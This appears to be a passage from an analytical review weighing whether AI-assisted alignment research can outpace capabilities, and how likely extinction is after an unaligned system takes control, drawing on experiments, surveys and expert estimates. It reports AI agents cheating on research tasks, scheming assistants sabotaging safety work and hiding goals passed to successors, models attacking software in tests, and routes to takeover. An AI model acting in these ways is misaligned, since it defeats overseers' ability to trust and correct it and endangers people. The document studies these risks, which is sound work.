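| Speed of alignment research | Speed of capability research | Alignment ready after | Human-level AI after | Alignment is late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Normal | Twice normal | 10 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Twice normal | Twice normal | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
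| Five times normal | Twice normal | 2 years | 2 years | 0 |
| Ten times normal | Ten times normal | 1 year | 5 months | 7 months |

Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally wouldn't cause alignment to be solved first, but it would shorten the pause in capabilities research needed for alignment to catch up. If both went ten times as fast, a six-year pause could be cut to about seven months. A developer might find the shorter pause just as hard to accept, because it would still give up six years' worth of progress at the normal pace.

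The table also assumes that AI starts helping now. If the speed-up began after two years, alignment would have eight years of work left and capability two, so alignment would have to speed up four times as much as capability. If it began after three years, alignment would have to speed up seven times as much. Waiting for better AI assistants therefore makes the assistants' task harder, unless developers hold capability back in the meantime.

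### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels the training data and makes many mistakes. The task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it does nearly as well as if the labels had been correct. The measure of success is

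gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score).

If the weak model scores 60% and correct labels would give 80%, a trained model that scores 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data they had not used to develop it, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

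The agents also cheated. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not foreseen any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

In a larger experiment in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in small open-weight models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The best methods reduced all ten on tests the agents had not seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

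For seven of the faults, the team also tested 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each fault. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. They caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but none of the reported methods involved cheating.

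The most relevant test for the plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little work, but matching the released model is a modest target, given how often that model did serious harm in Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity challenges. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

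The two experiments are good evidence that AI can already do some alignment research quickly and cheaply. They are much weaker evidence about alignment as a whole, because people had chosen the faults and supplied the scores. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is unknown. Each of their methods also needed only about 30 minutes of training. Some faults may appear only during days of work, so progress on those could be much slower.

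### Work that people can't easily check

Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Capability researchers can usually see whether a change raised a score. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately judge capability by their revenue, and can try again after a failure.

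Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI agent is scheming. Researchers can't safely test for a catastrophe directly, so they run other tests and judge what the results imply. People often get such judgements wrong, and if agents learn from human approval, the mistakes left in their work will tend to be ones reviewers miss.

Combining evidence from many papers is also difficult because the papers can share the same errors. Suppose ten papers each have a 50% chance of exposing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that hides scheming, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%. AI agents that share training data and methods are especially likely to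 make the same mistakes, and they can write papers faster than anyone can check how the papers depend on one another.

Carlsmith agrees that checking is a serious obstacle, but thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people can run experiments and test predictions. He would automate that part first and use it to find better ways of checking the more philosophical part. He also notes that the difficulty of checking will slow the automation of capability research and other valuable work, so companies have a commercial reason to overcome it.

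The experiments support the first step of his plan, but the second is still mostly a hope. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even routine experiments involve many judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it. Methods that split a hard judgement into smaller ones may help, but some of those will still be hard, and existing methods don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share weaknesses.

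### Assistants that are themselves unaligned

A scheming assistant could sabotage safety research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with this. Developers might find that the models they need don't scheme, they might detect and prevent scheming, or they might get good research out of schemers by checking everything closely, an option he calls "quite scary".

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent that helps to train and test its successor can pass on its own goals and hide the result. The successor is more capable, so it can do the same more effectively. They report that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

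Agents are also taking over more of the work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. People still set the direction and make the major decisions, so this is well short of full automation.

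Human supervision is thin, however. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Approval can also be a formality. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

These checks slow a company down, so competition gives it a reason to drop them. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. If nothing else slowed them down, the sessions would be five times as fast without those waits. But the people a company removed from the process might be the only ones who would notice a misaligned assistant.

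### Comparing the speed-ups

The best measurement of the pace of capability research is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If the whole field's models improved twice as fast, alignment research in the example would have to go five times as fast as before to be ready in time. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI has sped up alignment research overall. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the productivity gains of safety teams with those of other teams, using staff surveys or controlled trials.

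METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Estimates of how much gains in researchers' productivity speed up overall AI progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require about a fivefold increase in researchers' speed, whereas Anthropic's own estimate implied roughly a 40-fold increase.

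Extra research labour from AI could speed up alignment research more than capability research, which also depends on computing power. Suppose AI supplies ten times as much research labour to both fields while computing power stays the same. Under the square-root formula that Cotra uses, capability research would go about 3.2 times as fast, and human-level AI would arrive after 15 months. If alignment research needed only labour, it would go ten times as fast and finish after 12 months, three months before human-level AI arrived.

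But this result depends on people doing very little of the work. If people had to do 30% of the alignment work at their usual speed, before or after the agents did the rest, alignment would take 3.7 years. For alignment to be ready in time, people would have to do less than about 3% of the work. How much people check the agents' work therefore matters for the timing of the research as well as its quality. Developers could meet the deadline by leaving people out, but they would then have to trust work that people had not checked.

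Because the same agents can work on either alignment or capabilities, a company could move most of them to alignment at a critical moment and slow its capability research. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and from 20 July to 6 August it used most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its new Astra-class models to test safety and security improvements.

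On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Restricting one dangerous model can therefore leave a company doing almost as much research as before, and the amount of alignment research may not increase.

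## How likely extinction is if the first system is unaligned

If alignment research doesn't catch up in time, the first human-level AI will be unaligned. Premise 5 of the race argument is that an unaligned system with enough power to settle the outcome probably kills everyone. That takes four steps:

1. The system's goals conflict with human survival.
2. It acts on those goals even though people are trying to prevent it.
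3. It succeeds in taking control.
4. People die out, instead of living on without power.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives probabilities for an argument that covers most of the same steps. The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concentrates on the last two. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

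### Whether its goals would conflict with human survival

An unaligned system's goals are not necessarily deadly. Carlsmith points out that developers might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly, even if it still sought power in other ways they didn't want. This is probably the best reason to doubt the first step, because developers have a strong incentive to train hardest against the worst behaviour. A system's goals might also concern only the near future, and a system whose only goal is to finish today's task has little use for control of the world.

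The reply is that a conflict doesn't require ill will. Mythos 5, for example, attacked a software project even though it had nothing against the maintainer. Even a system that would never attack anyone could be indifferent to the food, water and climate people need.

Carlsmith, like Bostrom, doubts that greater intelligence would lead a system to better goals. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might learn to cooperate because it benefits them, but he doubts that this would protect people from systems much more powerful than they are.

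These replies show that many different goals could lead to a conflict, but not that nearly all unintended goals would, as a probability close to 100% requires.

### Whether it would act on them

Carlsmith supposes that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use. On that assumption, he gives a 65% chance that some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. This figure covers roughly the first two steps together.

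His main reason for doubt is that weaker systems would probably misbehave first and get caught. He calls these incidents "warning shots" and expects a good number of them before any very large failure. Companies, customers and governments would want to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, so they might respond in time.

But the warnings could stop while the danger remains, because a more capable system is better at predicting which attempts would fail and can avoid making them. It might behave well for years after its release, then make an attempt once other misaligned systems had disrupted society enough to give it a chance of success.

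People may also use a system they know to be dangerous. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and winning election strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimps don't care about helping people, and would seize power if it got them more food. Carlsmith thinks that once a pandemic began, it would be very hard to keep everyone from using them.

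The events of 2026 support both sides. Developers responded to the attacks during cybersecurity tests, but their response delayed AI by only weeks. They would find it much harder to heed a warning if that meant giving up a very profitable system.

### Whether it would succeed

Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that power-seeking on this scale would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The strongest reason for doubt is that a system could seek power and fail. It would need money, computing power and secrecy, and it would face whatever defences existed by then, including AI systems that do what people ask. A system could also outperform the best individual expert without outperforming a large organisation with good technology.

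RAND's team identified four things an AI would need to kill everyone. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support after society began to collapse. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, though it thought somebody might plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

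*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that taking control is much easier than killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The comparison favors the attacker, since a German army was already in the country and most of the Dutch could expect to survive an occupation. People who believed that an AI would eventually kill them might fight much harder. But the Observatory is right that a conqueror doesn't have to kill most of the people it conquers.

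Carlsmith adds that an AI might not need violence, because it could gain power by providing goods and services people want. People could also lose control without any one system defeating all the others, just as chimpanzees have no say in how humans run the world even though no single human rules it. This could happen if most of the strongest systems were misaligned and did most of the world's science and business, even while they competed with one another. People might try to share power with them, but Carlsmith doubts this would be stable, since systems with long-term goals would keep seeking more power.

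A slower takeoff would make success less likely, because defenders would have longer to prepare.

### Whether people would die out or only lose control

RAND's team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

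The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction by disease or climate change, although extinction by either means would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause but is not impossible.

The Observatory replies that an AI already in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so the difficulty of killing everyone in a single campaign matters much less. This is a good answer to whether an AI could cause extinction, but it doesn't explain why an AI that had already taken control would go on to kill the survivors.

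MIRI argues that people would die as a side effect, because the system would use the land and energy they depend on for something else. RAND leaves this possibility out by requiring that the AI adopt extinction as an objective. Humans have driven many species to extinction without trying to. But they have also kept many alive, sometimes at considerable expense, so an AI with even a slight preference for keeping people around might save some of them.

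Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that permanently losing control would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates disempowerment from existential catastrophe, and neither term means extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about half of the people alive on average. If that is right, most takeovers would not lead to extinction, and the word "kills" in premise 5 is the part most open to doubt.

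### Multiplying the steps

Like the five premises, the four steps multiply, with each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Here are two illustrative sets of figures:

| | Goals conflict | System acts | System succeeds | People die out | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |
| Sceptic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2% |

The pessimist's and the sceptic's estimates differ by at most a factor of three at each step, but their final results differ by a factor of 29.

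Carlsmith's own calculation has six premises, each assuming the ones before it, and covers the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
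| Misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **About 5%** |

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His original figures for the last three premises multiply to about a 25% chance of existential catastrophe if the first three are true. Replacing his 95% with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction lowers this to 6.5%. That combines two people's guesses, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether the question is about extinction or about losing control.

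Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give much too low an answer if one cause makes every step more likely. A developer in a hurry, for example, is more likely to give its system bad goals, miss the warnings, release it before defences are ready, and fail to ensure that it would at least spare people if it escaped control.

Suppose a hurried world and a careful world are equally likely, and each of the four steps to extinction has a 90% chance in the hurried world and a 10% chance in the careful one. The chance of extinction is then 66% in the hurried world and almost zero in the careful one, for an average of about 33%. Averaging each step's chance across the two worlds first, which gives 50%, and then multiplying the four averages would give only about 6%.

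The mistake is to forget that each step is evidence about which world this is. If the first step happens, the world is probably the hurried one, and the later steps become more likely:

| Step | Average over both worlds | Once the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Goals conflict | 50% | 50% |
| System acts | 50% | 82% |
| System succeeds | 50% | 89% |
| People die out | 50% | 90% |
| **Product** | **6%** | **33%** |

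For someone who already knows that developers are racing, the relevant figure in this example is the 66% for the hurried world, so even 33% is too low.

Carlsmith warns about this mistake and two others. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the total. A disaster could also happen even if one of the premises were false. But guessing the total directly can hide how many separate things have to happen. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though this is only a weak check because he had tried to keep his answers consistent. With low and high values for his six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

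### What surveys and individuals estimate

In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some participants one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, but the mean was 14–19% because a minority gave very high answers. For each version, between 41% and 51% of those asked put the risk at 10% or more.

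People who work on these risks give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The question did not specify AI as the cause.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier forecasting tournament put the probability of AI causing extinction this century much lower, at roughly 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a less extreme outcome, an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years.

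In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). According to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

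| Group | Date | Outcome | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | None | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| 655 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14% |
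| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
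| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | No proper safeguards | Over 10% |

None of the estimates in the table is conditional on a race. The unconditional ones average over every future the person considers possible, including those in which governments halt AI or nobody manages to build it. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% if the race continues and zero if it doesn't, and that the race has a 50% chance of continuing, would give an overall estimate of 10%. Irving's even odds are also an overall estimate.

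Two other estimates assume conditions closer to a race. MIRI's estimate of over 90% assumes that governments do not respond aggressively. The AI Futures Project's 75% assumes that developers go at full speed, but it covers any catastrophic loss of control, not only extinction. Both groups campaign for a halt or pause in AI development.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, a catastrophe is five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Much of the difference in risk may therefore reflect whether very capable AI exists at all. The forecasters also said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

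Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the dangers of competition between developers or states. The experts gave a 17% chance that this competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carry on as they are. No other question in these surveys is closer to being about a race, but its threshold for harm is far below extinction. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

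### How much weight the numbers can bear

Most people who attend a summit about threats to humanity already think the threats are serious. Their high estimates could reflect that selection, or they could reflect greater knowledge of the risks. One critic of the survey thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The 2023 survey reached a much broader group, but Grace and colleagues say its participants, who are experts in building AI, have no known skill at forecasting.

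Many of the figures also combine extinction with disempowerment. One of the summit's participants put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another participant's estimate covered only futures in which few or no human values survive. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt's view of what would follow. Together, these views imply about a 9% chance of extinction, so his estimate of the chance of disaster could be 35% or 9%, depending on whether "disaster" means takeover or extinction.

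Individual estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of disaster, have the same problem. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton says anybody who gives such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling".

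The effect of wording casts even more doubt on the estimates. In the 2023 survey, the median was 10% for a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI, but only 5% for a disaster caused by AI advances in general. The first is one of the ways the second could happen, so it can't be more likely. Respondents received their questions at random, and the same pattern had appeared in 2022, so a difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the gap. Mentioning loss of control probably made disaster easier to imagine.

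Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two versions of a question. The median was 5% when they were asked for a percentage, and about one in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so their answers might vary less. But if the format of a question can change answers that much, the difference between 5% and 10% in a survey means very little.

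The surveys are better evidence that informed people take the danger seriously than of how great it is. They count against claims that experts dismiss the risk or agree that disaster is coming, but they can't establish whether the probability is closest to 2%, 10% or 50%.

### Beliefs behind high and low estimates

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn off any system that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. People in the other see future AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

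Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

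These beliefs correspond roughly to the first three steps from misalignment to extinction. The three groups nearly agree about whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but they disagree sharply about whether people could still turn the system off. So they disagree more about whether an unaligned system would succeed than about whether it would try. Someone who doubts one step often doubts the others too, which helps explain why the estimates are so far apart.

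The survey is small, and only 10% of the people Field contacted took part. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of those researchers came from one fellowship programme. Even so, 77% of all participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many who doubt the more extreme claims therefore still want their field to take the subject seriously.

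The least concerned participants also knew the least about ideas from AI safety. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard it. Field infers that explaining these ideas clearly would be a good first step in communicating the risks. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the arguments weak may stop reading early. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Neither survey shows whether learning about the risk made people worried or worry led them to learn about it.
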